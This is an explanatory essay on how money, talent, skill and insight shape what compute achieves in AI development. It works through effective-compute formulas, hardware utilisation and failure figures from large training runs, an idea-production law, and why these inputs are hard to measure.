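# Second-order inputs to AI progress: how money, skill, insight and talent shape what compute can achieve

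## What are the second-order inputs to AI progress?

Developers build the artificial intelligence (AI) systems now in wide use by training models. A computer runs a learning procedure over a large body of data, adjusting the model's internal numbers until the model does its task well. AI progress means that new models can do more than old ones, or the same for less. People who try to explain, forecast or regulate that progress usually begin with its inputs, the things a developer needs to produce a better model. The first-order inputs are computing power, data and the learning algorithm, which are used directly in making the model. Money, talent, skill and insight are second-order inputs because they determine how much computing power and data a developer has, and how much capability the developer gets out of them.

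GPT-3, a text generator that the company OpenAI released in 2020, shows both levels. Ben Buchanan describes how it was made in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a paper from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. The engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of human writing. They built a model with around 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and trained it to predict the next word in a sentence. High-performance computers ran the training for days. The run itself used only text, a procedure for learning from it, and a great deal of arithmetic.

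But much had to be in place before the run could start. Someone had to pay for the machines. OpenAI needed a team that could keep a large cluster of computers working on one problem, including people who knew which parts of a trillion words to throw away. The team also needed a model design, and could draw on the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers had published in 2017. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, points out in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) that developers also make trial runs to adjust the design and settings, so a system's total cost can differ a good deal from the cost of its final run.

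### The basic terms

*Compute* is the amount of computing work that goes into building or running an AI system. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Heim likens the count to a distance. It tells you how far the computer has to go, while the time the journey takes depends on the vehicle. (People also use "compute" for a speed, in FLOP per second, and loosely for the chips themselves. For comparing training runs, the count is what matters.)

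A finished model also needs compute every time somebody uses it, and this use has become more important. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model use more compute while it works out an answer. The phrase "the training run" therefore simplifies what is now a series of runs.

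*Effective compute* is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods a developer uses with it, relative to some baseline method. If C is the number of FLOP and A the relative efficiency, then effective compute is A × C. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the requirement doubles A. The paper gives a simple illustration using the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By this measure, a run of 10²¹ FLOP with 2026 methods has an effective compute of 7 × 10²³ FLOP in 2019 terms. The figure applies only to that task and level of performance, and Cunningham and colleagues add that a fuller account would have to allow for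 gains that vary with scale.

Definitions of effective compute vary a little. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also counts cheaper hardware, measured in FLOP per dollar, as a rise in effective compute. This is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't separate what a developer's money buys from what its methods achieve, as the narrower definition does.

*Talent* means the people available to a developer or country who can do AI research and engineering. *Skill* is what those people and their teams can do in practice, including know-how that nobody has written down. Economists call this unwritten know-how tacit knowledge. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes it as hard to state precisely, held by individuals, and learned by working alongside someone more experienced. *Insight* is new knowledge about how to build better systems,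 such as a better architecture, training method or way of preparing data.

Talent, skill and insight are easy to confuse because the same employee may supply all three. When that employee leaves, the company loses their talent and skill but keeps any insight it has already put into its code. If the company publishes that insight, everyone else has it too. But people usually need some tacit knowledge to interpret and adapt written instructions, so a rival that reads the paper still needs skilled people to use it.

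Some measures deliberately combine these inputs. In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), Miles Brundage suggested measuring the human effort that goes into inventing algorithms in "quality-adjusted research years", which count a year of work by a very good researcher for more than a year by an average one. The number of years represents talent, and the quality adjustment roughly represents skill.

### Two lists and how they fit together

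The division into first- and second-order inputs combines two lists that people in AI policy already use. The shorter list is the *AI triad* of data, algorithms and computing power. Computer scientists had long divided machine learning this way, and Buchanan's paper presented the triad to policymakers as a framework, summarizing it in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data."

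In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe (2018) gives a longer list of key inputs to AI progress, which are "plausibly" compute, talent, data, insight and money. Dafoe then asks, "Can we sensibly operationalize these, or find useful proxies for them?" To operationalise a concept is to specify what to count in order to measure it. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something that can't be measured directly, as a university degree might stand in for skill. Dafoe wanted the answers broken down by company and country, to learn how much of each input each one has and how fast that is changing.

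Buchanan and Dafoe both list compute and data. Dafoe has insight in place of Buchanan's algorithms, and adds talent and money, which have no counterpart in the triad. The lists differ because Buchanan was explaining what a machine learning system consists of, which doesn't require mentioning talent or money, while Dafoe was asking what drives the field forward.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI, or the "AI triad". People supply the expertise "to orchestrate the AI triad" and so produce a trained model. In the paper's diagram, all three technical inputs require human capital, so human expertise acts on each input rather than being a fourth one. People gather and clean the data, write the algorithms, design and build the computing hardware, and operate the training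 process.

Some human work goes into a model more or less directly. Sastry and colleagues mention the people who demonstrate a task to a model or grade its answers, and cite an estimate of $5 billion for the data-labelling market in 2023. This labour reaches the training run as data, which makes it a first-order input at that point. Most of the people who do it are not talent in the sense of people who can do AI research.

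Cunningham and colleagues describe the two steps more formally. In their basic model, human researchers and existing AI systems improve algorithmic efficiency, which combines with training compute to produce capability. Adding researchers therefore raises capability only by improving algorithms.

"First-order" and "second-order" are not established terms here and are best taken as convenient labels. The nearest precedent is *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (Imbrie, Kania and Laskai, 2020), which compares the United States and China. It calls hardware, data and algorithms the "core elements" of AI capability, and the workforce, research funding and commercial investment its "critical enablers". Behind these it places a third layer of "systemic drivers", such as universities, immigration and networks of research collaboration, and one could evidently keep adding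 layers.

"Order" refers to causal distance from the training run, not importance, so a distant cause can be decisive. Imbrie and colleagues judged that American strengths in talent, research and semiconductors take decades to build and are hard to buy or copy quickly. Dafoe raised the possibility of an "insight overhang", in which an algorithmic breakthrough suddenly lets developers do much more, and cited a fairly simple algorithmic change that had massively improved performance on Atari video games. Whether such episodes outweigh the steady growth of compute is an empirical question.

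The second-order inputs (money, talent, skill and insight) affect how large a share of the world's compute a given developer can get and what it can do with it. The physical supply chain is also removed from the training run, but it affects how much compute exists and what it costs. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces this chain from compute to chips, then to the machines and materials that chipmakers use, and then to electricity and refined minerals. A single firm does close to ninety percent of the advanced packaging that current AI chips require. Money stops helping when an input is unavailable, which Akimitsu argues is a much greater danger in a concentrated supply chain than a higher price.

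### Where do algorithms belong?

Algorithms are hard to classify because the word covers both the code a computer executes and the ideas behind it. Sastry and colleagues use it for source code, which specifies everything from the model's architecture to the training method. This code is a first-order input because it goes into the training run as directly as data does. The discovery that a certain architecture works well is an insight, a second-order input that came earlier, from reasoning and experiments.

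The Transformer illustrates the difference between having an insight and having the algorithm that came from it. Sastry and colleagues note that its inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had available, so the advance lay in the idea. After publication, any competent team could write the code and run it without having had the insight. That a team has the algorithm is no sign that it could find the next one.

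Suppose two developers run identical code on identical data with the same amount of compute. Apart from random variation, they will get the same model, even if one has spent ten times as much money and employs far better researchers. The extra money and talent can affect the model only by providing more compute, better data or different code.

In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Compute 101*, the historian Chris Miller asked Heim what the inputs to better algorithms are. "I think naively you can just say, 'Talent,'" Heim answered, adding that it also depends on how hard one pushes the talented people. The answer is sensible but, as "naively" suggests, incomplete, because researchers also need machines to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues extend their basic model with *experimental compute*, which is used to improve algorithms rather than to produce the final model, and they report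 that AI companies often devote a large part of their compute to it. Compute can therefore contribute to a model directly, through training, or indirectly, through experiments that improve algorithms, and the same chip can be used for both at different times.

Insight can also improve data rather than algorithms. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, "through better algorithms or data", and so calls the common name "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. A better way to filter web pages, for example, is just as much an insight, even though it changes the data and not the training code.

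### Other ways of dividing the inputs

Many authors do not separate inputs into two levels. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, for example, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2026) lists expertise and energy alongside data and compute, and calls the four together the "means of prediction". Kasy is concerned with power, and argues that whoever controls the inputs chooses what an AI system optimises for. A single level suits that purpose, since people who withhold their expertise can stop a project as surely as people who withhold chips. But the same brief's production function of AI, the formula that relates inputs to performance, includes only data and compute, presumably because it describes a training run and expertise can't be added to a training run by the unit.

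Competition regulators also prefer a flat list. The *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, issued by the British, European and American authorities, names specialised chips, compute, data at scale and specialist technical expertise as critical ingredients. The British regulator, the CMA, covers access to data, compute, expertise and funding side by side in its 2024 *AI Foundation Models technical update report*. A flat list suits regulators because they want to know what a newcomer might lack, which could be any of these inputs.

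A flat list of inputs leads to double counting when someone tries to divide up the credit for progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of researchers, asked how much less progress there would have been over the past decade with half as much of any one of five inputs: researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computation, work on training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. But funding pays for computers and researchers, and researchers produce the algorithms. Half the funding would also mean less compute and fewer researchers, so the answers overlap and cannot be added together. Avoiding this double counting is probably the best reason to keep the levels separate.

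Another classification adds engineering quality to data, compute and algorithms as a fourth direct input. Heim notes that modern computers often sit partly idle because their connections deliver information more slowly than their processors can handle it, and a good engineering team will get more out of the same machines than a poor one. It seems odd to call engineering quality an indirect input when it can lead two developers with the same chips, data and published method to end up with different models.

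Whether this counts against the two-level scheme depends on how finely one describes the run. If "algorithm" means the method as a research paper describes it, engineering quality is a separate, direct input. If it means the exact code and settings, and "compute" means the operations the machines actually carried out, then those two inputs already include the effects of the engineers' skill. The second description is tidier, but outsiders can hardly ever use it because companies seldom publish their full code or the details of their runs. An observer who compares two developers by their chips and published methods will therefore find a gap that these inputs do not explain, and some of that gap will be due to skill.

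## How do money, talent and insight change what compute can achieve?

Effective compute, the product of method efficiency (A) and FLOP (C), can be broken down further. The number of FLOP depends on what a developer pays for chips, how much arithmetic a dollar of chip time could deliver, and how much of that arithmetic the engineers actually get done. Written out, this gives four factors:

effective compute = spending × peak FLOP per dollar × share of peak speed used × method efficiency

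Spending is the cost of the machines during the run. Peak FLOP per dollar is the amount of computation a dollar would buy if the chips were never idle. Money determines the first factor, skill mostly affects the third, and insight raises the fourth. Talent has no factor of its own because it is the supply of people who provide skill and insight.

For a realistic value of the second factor, one can take the figures that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use to turn FLOP into dollars. Their chip, Nvidia's H800, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A dollar therefore buys between 1.2 and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at peak. At 2 × 10¹⁸, two imaginary labs might compare like this:

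| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $100 million | $40 million |
| Peak FLOP per dollar | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Share of peak speed used | 30% | 45% |
| Method efficiency | 1 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 6 × 10²⁵ | about 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

Lab B gets 1.8 times as much effective compute as Lab A with 40% of the money (0.4 × 1.5 × 3 = 1.8). With better engineering alone (method efficiency 1), it would have reached only 60% of Lab A's total.

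Skill and insight are worth more to labs that spend more, because the factors multiply. If Lab A raised its share of peak speed from 30% to 45%, it would gain as much as it would by spending another $50 million. The same improvement would save Lab B only $20 million. This is one reason the developers with the most chips can afford to pay so much for good engineers.

### What the money buys

A developer can buy chips or rent them. *GATE* prices an H100, a close relative of the H800, at roughly $30,000 and puts its peak output at about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar each year. An owner who kept the chip busy for two years would match the figure in the example, not counting the cost of power, cooling and the network that links the chips. GATE also assumes that the stock of compute loses about 30% of its value to wear and obsolescence each year, so a developer has to keep spending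 to maintain it.

A bigger budget doesn't buy proportionally more compute if everyone's budget grows at once. A new chip plant takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, and in GATE, the cost of expanding the world's compute rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion. AI developers' budgets are growing quickly. Josh You reports on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

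Money also pays for people. Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using the documents they published when they went public. For the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax reported $142 million for research and development (R&D) compute and $48 million for staff. Z.ai's figures for the first half of that year were $183 million and $72 million. The "spending" term in the formula excludes wages, but good staff can raise the last two factors by achieving a higher share of peak speed or developing a better method.

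Here too, doubling the money may not double the input. In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to measure the returns to research, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out that heavy spending can raise the price of research, and that the next researcher hired may be less productive than the current average.

AI labs also buy data, some of which now comes from well-paid professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys. Mercor, a firm that supplies such experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. Qiezi's *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) takes these revenue figures from a report in The Information and adds that around two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the experts. The formula has no separate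 term for data, so buying better data counts as a rise in method efficiency.

### How skill gets more out of the same chips

*Model FLOP utilisation*, or MFU, is the share of the hardware's peak speed that a model uses. Engineers calculate it by multiplying the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes each second by the FLOP each token needs, then dividing by the peak speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the usual shortcut of six FLOP per parameter per token. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and about four more operations when the training procedure works backwards through the model to correct it. For longer texts, the estimate needs a further term.

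Nobody gets the full advertised speed out of an AI chip. An H100 is advertised at 989 trillion FLOP per second but manages about 794.5 trillion on plain matrix multiplication, the operation it does best, according to an engineering handbook that *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites. That paper's own training runs, on 128 H100s, averaged 558 trillion per chip, or 56% of the advertised peak and 70% of the practical peak.

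Larger jobs lose more time because the chips have to exchange results. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* estimates that communication takes 10 to 15% of the time on 64 GPUs (the processors that do most AI training), and that splitting a model into four consecutive stages leaves chips waiting for work another 15 to 25% of the time. Careless placement wastes much more time. On a cluster of 512 GPUs, assigning machines to a job at random can make it two to three times slower, because traffic between the machines clogs the network.

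But cluster size alone does not determine utilization. ByteDance's MegaScale system reached 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a steady 21% for Reflection AI, which trained its first open-weight model on 6,144 newer GPUs. Elon Musk's company xAI was getting around 11% from about 500,000 GPUs, according to a person who described an internal memo to The Information. A researcher at a rival firm called that appallingly low, but acknowledged that most competitors struggle to pass 40%. If these figures are right, a developer at 40% could do the same work as xAI with fewer than 140,000 of its chips.

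These percentages allow only a rough comparison between teams, because the chips and models differ. Reflection's 21% is about 470 trillion useful FLOP per second on each GPU, not very far below the 558 trillion that was 56% on the older chip.

The work that raises utilisation is often obscure engineering rather than discovery about AI. Reflection's engineers noticed that one small routine was taking up so much of each GPU that communication routines had to wait. They swapped it for another version of the same calculation, which shortened each training step by 10%. They also found that Python was pausing to clear unused memory at different moments on different machines, and each pause held up all the other machines. They made every machine clear its memory at the same time, once every 50 steps.

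One slow machine can hold back thousands of healthy ones. *Guard* (2026) describes a system for finding such machines during large, months-long training runs. Monitoring machines during training and choosing them more carefully cut the average step from 17 seconds to 10. Checking machines more thoroughly before use then raised model FLOPs utilization (MFU) from 14% to 17%, and the average time between failures from 9.2 hours to 16.7.

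### Failures and lost time

Large training runs break down often. If each network link fails on average once in five years, a cluster with 100,000 links will have a failure about every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, similarly estimates less than half an hour to the first failure. One broken component can halt the entire job. Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

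How much training time is lost to failures depends on how fast a team recovers. Meta still spent over 90% of the time training, thanks to automated recovery. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 95 to 97% for a job on about 32,000 GPUs. It also describes a worse kind of fault, in which a chip produces wrong numbers without raising an error and the run continues. These errors often needed manual investigation, and the engineers built a tool that repeats the training on individual servers and compares the results.

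Reflection published an unusually full account of its lost training time. Its run recovered from 103 interruptions in 21.9 days. The median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step, but the machines then needed at least another half hour to get back to nearly full speed. In 19 cases the job crashed again before they did. The final model kept the steps from 77% of the time, and for 1.7 days Reflection was using the cluster for something else. Before the last fifth of the steps, the team relaunched the job with all the fixes it had accumulated. The share of time spent on steps the model kept then rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, which meant a quarter more training per day from the same machines.

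A developer also pays for the lost hours, so the third factor in the formula should include them. Reflection's average MFU, including slow restarts, was 18%, and 77% of 18% is about 14%. A calculation from the model's size and training data gives a similar figure. The model has 23.4 billion active parameters per token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which at six FLOP per parameter per token comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At its theoretical peak, the cluster would have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 21.9 days, so about 13% of its capacity went into the model.

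Skill in this sense has a lower ceiling than method efficiency. A team at 30% of peak can improve by at most a factor of 3.3, or about 2.7 given the H100's practical limit.

### How insight raises capability per FLOP

Reflection's model also illustrates the effect of an insight, the *mixture of experts* design, which divides much of a model into separate blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. The model has 501.3 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion for any one token, so processing a token takes about a twentieth of the FLOP it would take if every parameter were used. The gain in efficiency is less than twentyfold, because a model that uses a few of its blocks for each token is generally less capable than one of the same size that uses them all. But if the model outperforms an ordinary model trained with the same FLOP, the design has raised A.

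These factors affect each other. A mixture of experts has to send tokens back and forth between chips that hold different blocks, and the chips aren't calculating while they wait for tokens. A developer may accept this lower utilisation in return for a larger gain in method efficiency. Low MFU is therefore weak evidence of poor engineering unless the models being compared are similar.

Unlike money, insight can also get more out of chips that are already running. GATE distinguishes between better chip designs, which help only with chips bought from then on, and better software, which makes every existing chip more useful. If a lab finds a method that halves the compute it needs, its existing chips can immediately do twice as much, and the method doesn't wear out as the chips do.

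### The production of ideas

The formula for effective compute takes A as given. To say where A comes from, economists use a law that Charles Jones introduced to describe how research raises productivity in a whole economy. Erdil and colleagues write it as

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is efficiency, here the capability a developer gets per FLOP. The derivative dA/dt is how fast A is rising at time t, and dividing it by A gives the proportional growth rate. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers or the money spent on research. The constant θ (theta) sets how productive research is overall.

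The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the growth rate. Economists usually find a λ below 1, because research is hard to divide up and people duplicate each other's work, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by the square root of 2, about 1.4.

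The exponent β (beta) describes how past progress affects further progress. If β is positive, A^(−β) shrinks as A grows, so ideas get harder to find and the same effort yields slower growth. GATE, which applies the same law to both chips and software, calls this "fishing out" because people catch the easy fish first. A negative β would mean that old ideas make new ones easier to find. With β = 0.5, a fourfold rise in efficiency halves the growth rate that a given effort produces. If λ is also 0.5, a lab needs four times the effort to restore the original growth rate.

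Steady growth therefore requires research effort to keep growing. The right-hand side of the law stays constant only if the rise in I^λ offsets the fall in A^(−β), which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as I. Erdil and colleagues call λ/β the returns to research effort, r.

### A level and a growth rate

A lab that doubles the compute in its next training run doubles its effective compute at once, but gets no further gain from the increase. Doubling research effort has no immediate effect, but the lab's efficiency starts to grow faster.

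Suppose that β = 0, λ = 0.5 and efficiency is growing threefold a year, which is somewhat faster than in the studies GATE cites, where the compute needed for a given result halved every 9 to 16 months. Threefold growth corresponds to a continuous rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. Doubling research effort multiplies this rate by 1.41 to give 1.55, so efficiency now grows by a factor of e^1.55, or about 4.7, each year. After one year the lab's efficiency is 4.7/3, or about 1.6, times what it would have been, and after two years it is 2.5 times. The lab overtakes the one that doubled its training compute after about 18 months.

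That result depends heavily on β. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with β = 0.5, starting from the same growth rate and an efficiency of 1.

| Time since the doubling | Twice the training compute | Twice the research effort, β = 0 | Twice the research effort, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 2× | 1× | 1× |
| 1 year | 2× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| 2 years | 2× | 2.5× | 1.5× |
| 3 years | 2× | 3.9× | 1.6× |
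| Long run | 2× | no limit | approaches 2× |

When ideas get harder to find, the lab that is ahead has already used up more of the easy ones, so its growth slows sooner. Its lead approaches 2^(λ/β), which is 2 with these values, so doubling research effort never quite matches doubling compute. If β were 0.25, the lead would approach 4. Anyone who argues that research effort beats compute, or the reverse, is assuming something about λ and β, and both are hard to establish. Erdil and colleagues tried the law on several kinds of software and found that data on research inputs often can't even rule out λ = 0, which would mean the measured effort makes no difference.

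### Experiments need compute too

So far the research input has been people or money, which leaves out the compute that researchers need to test whether a new method works. Erdil and colleagues give this as an example of a missing input, because someone who explains software progress by the number of researchers may overlook the growth in compute for experiments.

OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of that went on the final training runs of released models. Their estimates for one-year periods at MiniMax and Z.ai are 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP may well differ, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

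*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) shows the same pattern for a single model, Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. The final run took between 0.9% and 15.5% of all the compute used for research and development, depending on the component and the phase of training. The share was much higher for the language model, the most standard component, than for the others, presumably because the developers could rely on other people's published methods and had less to find out for themselves.

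Denain and Wu looked for the same effect between companies. A developer that is catching up can learn what works from the leaders, so it should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds.

Insight thus depends partly on compute, a first-order input. In the law, I becomes a combination of researchers' work and experimental compute, though how far one can substitute for the other is disputed. A lab also has to divide its compute between final runs and experiments. An hour of chip time used on the final run raises effective compute now, while an hour used on experiments may raise method efficiency for every later run. OpenAI could in principle have put all $5 billion into final runs and had ten times the training compute, but it would have known much less about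 what to train.

### What the formulas leave out

Under the law, the growth rate responds as soon as I changes. In practice, a lab that decides to double its research staff needs time to find people, and the new hires need time to learn the unwritten know-how of their colleagues. The law also counts only the total amount of research effort, so it predicts the same progress from two teams of equal size even if only one works well together. GATE partly accounts for delays by making it more expensive to build quickly. But it measures research by total investment, so it does not capture hiring or how a company organises its people.

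The history of xAI suggests that these omissions matter. According to Musk, the company built Colossus, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, in only 122 days (Fortune, 2024). Its fleet later grew to about five times that size, and xAI was getting 11% of peak speed from it. In March 2026 Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was starting again from the foundations. By then nine of Musk's eleven cofounders had left, according to Fortune (2026).

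The formula would show xAI's trouble as a low third factor but wouldn't explain it. The departures may have had little to do with it. The Information offers a more ordinary reason, that researchers use chips in bursts and then stop to study the results. SpaceX, which acquired xAI, now rents some of its computing capacity to other companies, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic and Google among the customers. The rentals would make sense if those companies can get more out of the same chips, but SpaceX may also have more chips than it needs.

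## Why is compute easier to measure than the factors behind it?

Outsiders know roughly how many chips xAI has, but they can only guess how well its engineers work together. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* drew a similar contrast: "Algorithmic innovation and data are difficult to track, but compute is unusually quantifiable." Nobody has charted talent or insight the way this analysis charted compute. It estimated the compute behind well-known AI systems and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet, an image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go.

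### Estimating the compute of a training run

The usual estimate for a language model is the shortcut of six FLOP per parameter per token, which also gave the total for Reflection's run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters active for each token and D the number of training tokens, including repeats.

"Attention Is All You Need" reports all the figures needed for this estimate. Its larger Transformer model had 213 million parameters and was trained for 300,000 steps on about 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. The formula gives 6 × 2.13 × 10⁸ × 7.5 × 10⁹, or about 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

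Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database of models, counts the same run layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸. The shortcut gives a higher estimate mainly because 62 million of the parameters are in tables that turn words into numbers, and looking up a word takes almost no arithmetic. OpenAI's figure for the run is equivalent to about 7.7 × 10¹⁸. The highest of the three estimates is less than 40% above the lowest.

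If a developer describes its hardware but not its model, analysts multiply the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed per chip and the share of that speed they assume the chips reached. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example from the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI, in which a model trained for 370,000 H100 chip-hours used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At their advertised peak, the chips would have performed 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, which implies that they ran at about half speed.

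The hardware method is less reliable because it requires a guess about the engineers' skill. Epoch AI says large runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of the hardware's peak performance. If a run achieved only 11%, as xAI reportedly did, assuming the typical range would overstate its compute by a factor of 2.7 to 4.5. Counting operations avoids this guess, and Epoch AI prefers that method when enough information is available.

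The two methods often agree closely. For AlexNet, OpenAI estimated 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP from the hardware and 4.7 × 10¹⁷ from the operations. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three. That is good enough to chart a 300,000-fold increase but too rough to rank two models that used similar amounts of compute.

Measuring past compute well doesn't guarantee a good forecast. When Heim updated the analysis in *Transformative AI and Compute*, the new data gave a doubling time of 3.6 months for the original period, close to OpenAI's trend. But for 2012 to mid-2021 the doubling time was 6.2 months, and only three systems had used more compute than AlphaGo Zero. Heim also warned that the choice of systems to include was somewhat arbitrary.

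### What makes an input countable?

An input is easy to count if it comes in a natural unit, one unit is as good as another, and you can add amounts together. It also helps if buying or using the input leaves a physical or commercial trace. The count is only worth making if results depend on the amount of the input in a reasonably stable way.

| Input | Natural unit | Interchangeable units? | Do amounts add up? | Trace | Stable relation to results? |
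|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | FLOP | Nearly | Yes | Chips, electricity, rental bills | Yes, if methods stay the same |
| Data | Token | No | Only without overlap | Files, usually secret | Only at similar quality |
| Money | Dollar | Yes, at a given date | Yes | Accounts, often not split by purpose | Loose |
| Talent | Person | No | Only as a headcount | Job records | Loose |
| Skill | None | No | No | Almost none | Known only from results |
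| Insight | None | No | No | Papers and patents, if any | Irregular |

Compute is easier to measure because a FLOP on one chip does much the same job as a FLOP on another, so analysts can convert very different chips into a common unit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a total that includes chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Brundage's quality-adjusted research year would provide a common unit for researchers, but analysts would first have to decide how many average researchers a very good one is worth.

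FLOP isn't a perfect measure of compute. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and Epoch AI counts every operation equally. If a developer doesn't report the precision it used, an estimate based on the hardware can be off by a factor of four. A thousand small runs also aren't equivalent to one large run, even if they use the same total FLOP. OpenAI noted that compute per model differed greatly from total compute because only a limited number of chips could usefully work on one model at once.

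In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim describes compute as varying along roughly one dimension, while data and algorithms can vary along several. One dataset may be larger than another but more repetitive, or cleaner but contain little computer code. Any single measure of a dataset requires weighing these qualities against each other, and the right weights depend on what the developer wants the model to do.

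Talent is hard to measure because researchers' contributions don't simply add up. Two researchers may achieve less than twice as much as one, as a λ below 1 implies, or more than twice as much if each knows something the other needs. A headcount also weights everyone equally, although a few people seem to have contributed far more than most to AI progress.

Insight is harder still to measure, because everyone can use an idea at once. It makes sense to ask what share of the world's chips a company has, since its rivals can't use the chips in its data centres, but a published idea can't be divided into shares. If two labs separately make the same discovery, the world gains only one idea, even though both did the work. An idea also has no fixed value, since it may be worth more to a developer with more compute or better data.

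Of these factors, skill leaves the least direct evidence. An experienced engineer may notice that a training run is going wrong and fix it in an hour, and the only record is that the run succeeded. An observer can infer skill from such results, but using that inference to explain the same results would be circular.

Money is easy to measure in most respects. Companies keep accounts, and dollars are interchangeable and can be added up. The weakness of spending as a measure is that two labs can spend the same amount very differently.

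### People and money in the official record

Economists who study scientific research can often follow both the people and the money, because scientists' patents and public grants leave records that reveal a good deal about their careers. *Measuring AI Inputs* (Prasanna Tambe, 2024) explains why this works badly for AI. Software developers, including the most accomplished, rarely leave reliable patent records. Companies often pay for AI development from their own budgets, so there may be no public grant to trace.

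Data from LinkedIn and from firms that analyse job advertisements and employment histories fill part of the gap, but researchers have no agreed list of AI skills. One study might count regression, a standard statistical technique, and another might leave it out. They would then report different numbers of AI workers at the same company, though both counts could be correct under their own definitions.

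Tambe, writing about companies that use AI as well as those that build it, found measurement gaps well beyond talent and concluded that, of the factors that separate firms trying to use AI, "few are measurable and fewer still are measured." A company's data is hard to value because information about what shoppers like may go out of date quickly, while X-ray images may stay useful for years. Software spending is a poor measure because much of the best AI software is free. Compute can also be hard to count for a company, even if it is easy to count for a particular model. An analyst can track what a company spends on its own servers, but cloud bills are hard to obtain and hard to convert into amounts of computing.

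Two years later, official US statistics had closed few of these gaps. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, has no product categories devoted to AI. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) points out that the BEA's tables distinguish three types of blade for powered circular saws but have only one general category for engineering services. Trade statistics mix AI chips with other chips. A National Science Foundation survey asked companies about research spending on AI in 2019, and 2,590 reported some, but the question has not appeared consistently since. Highfill and colleagues suggest using employment in occupations such as data scientist as a rough guide, though people in these jobs also do other work. New official surveys would take many years.

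The BEA plans to publish something sooner. In June 2026 its director, Vipin Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year, including data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. A figure for algorithm development would be welcome, but it would most likely measure what companies had spent looking for better methods rather than what they had found.

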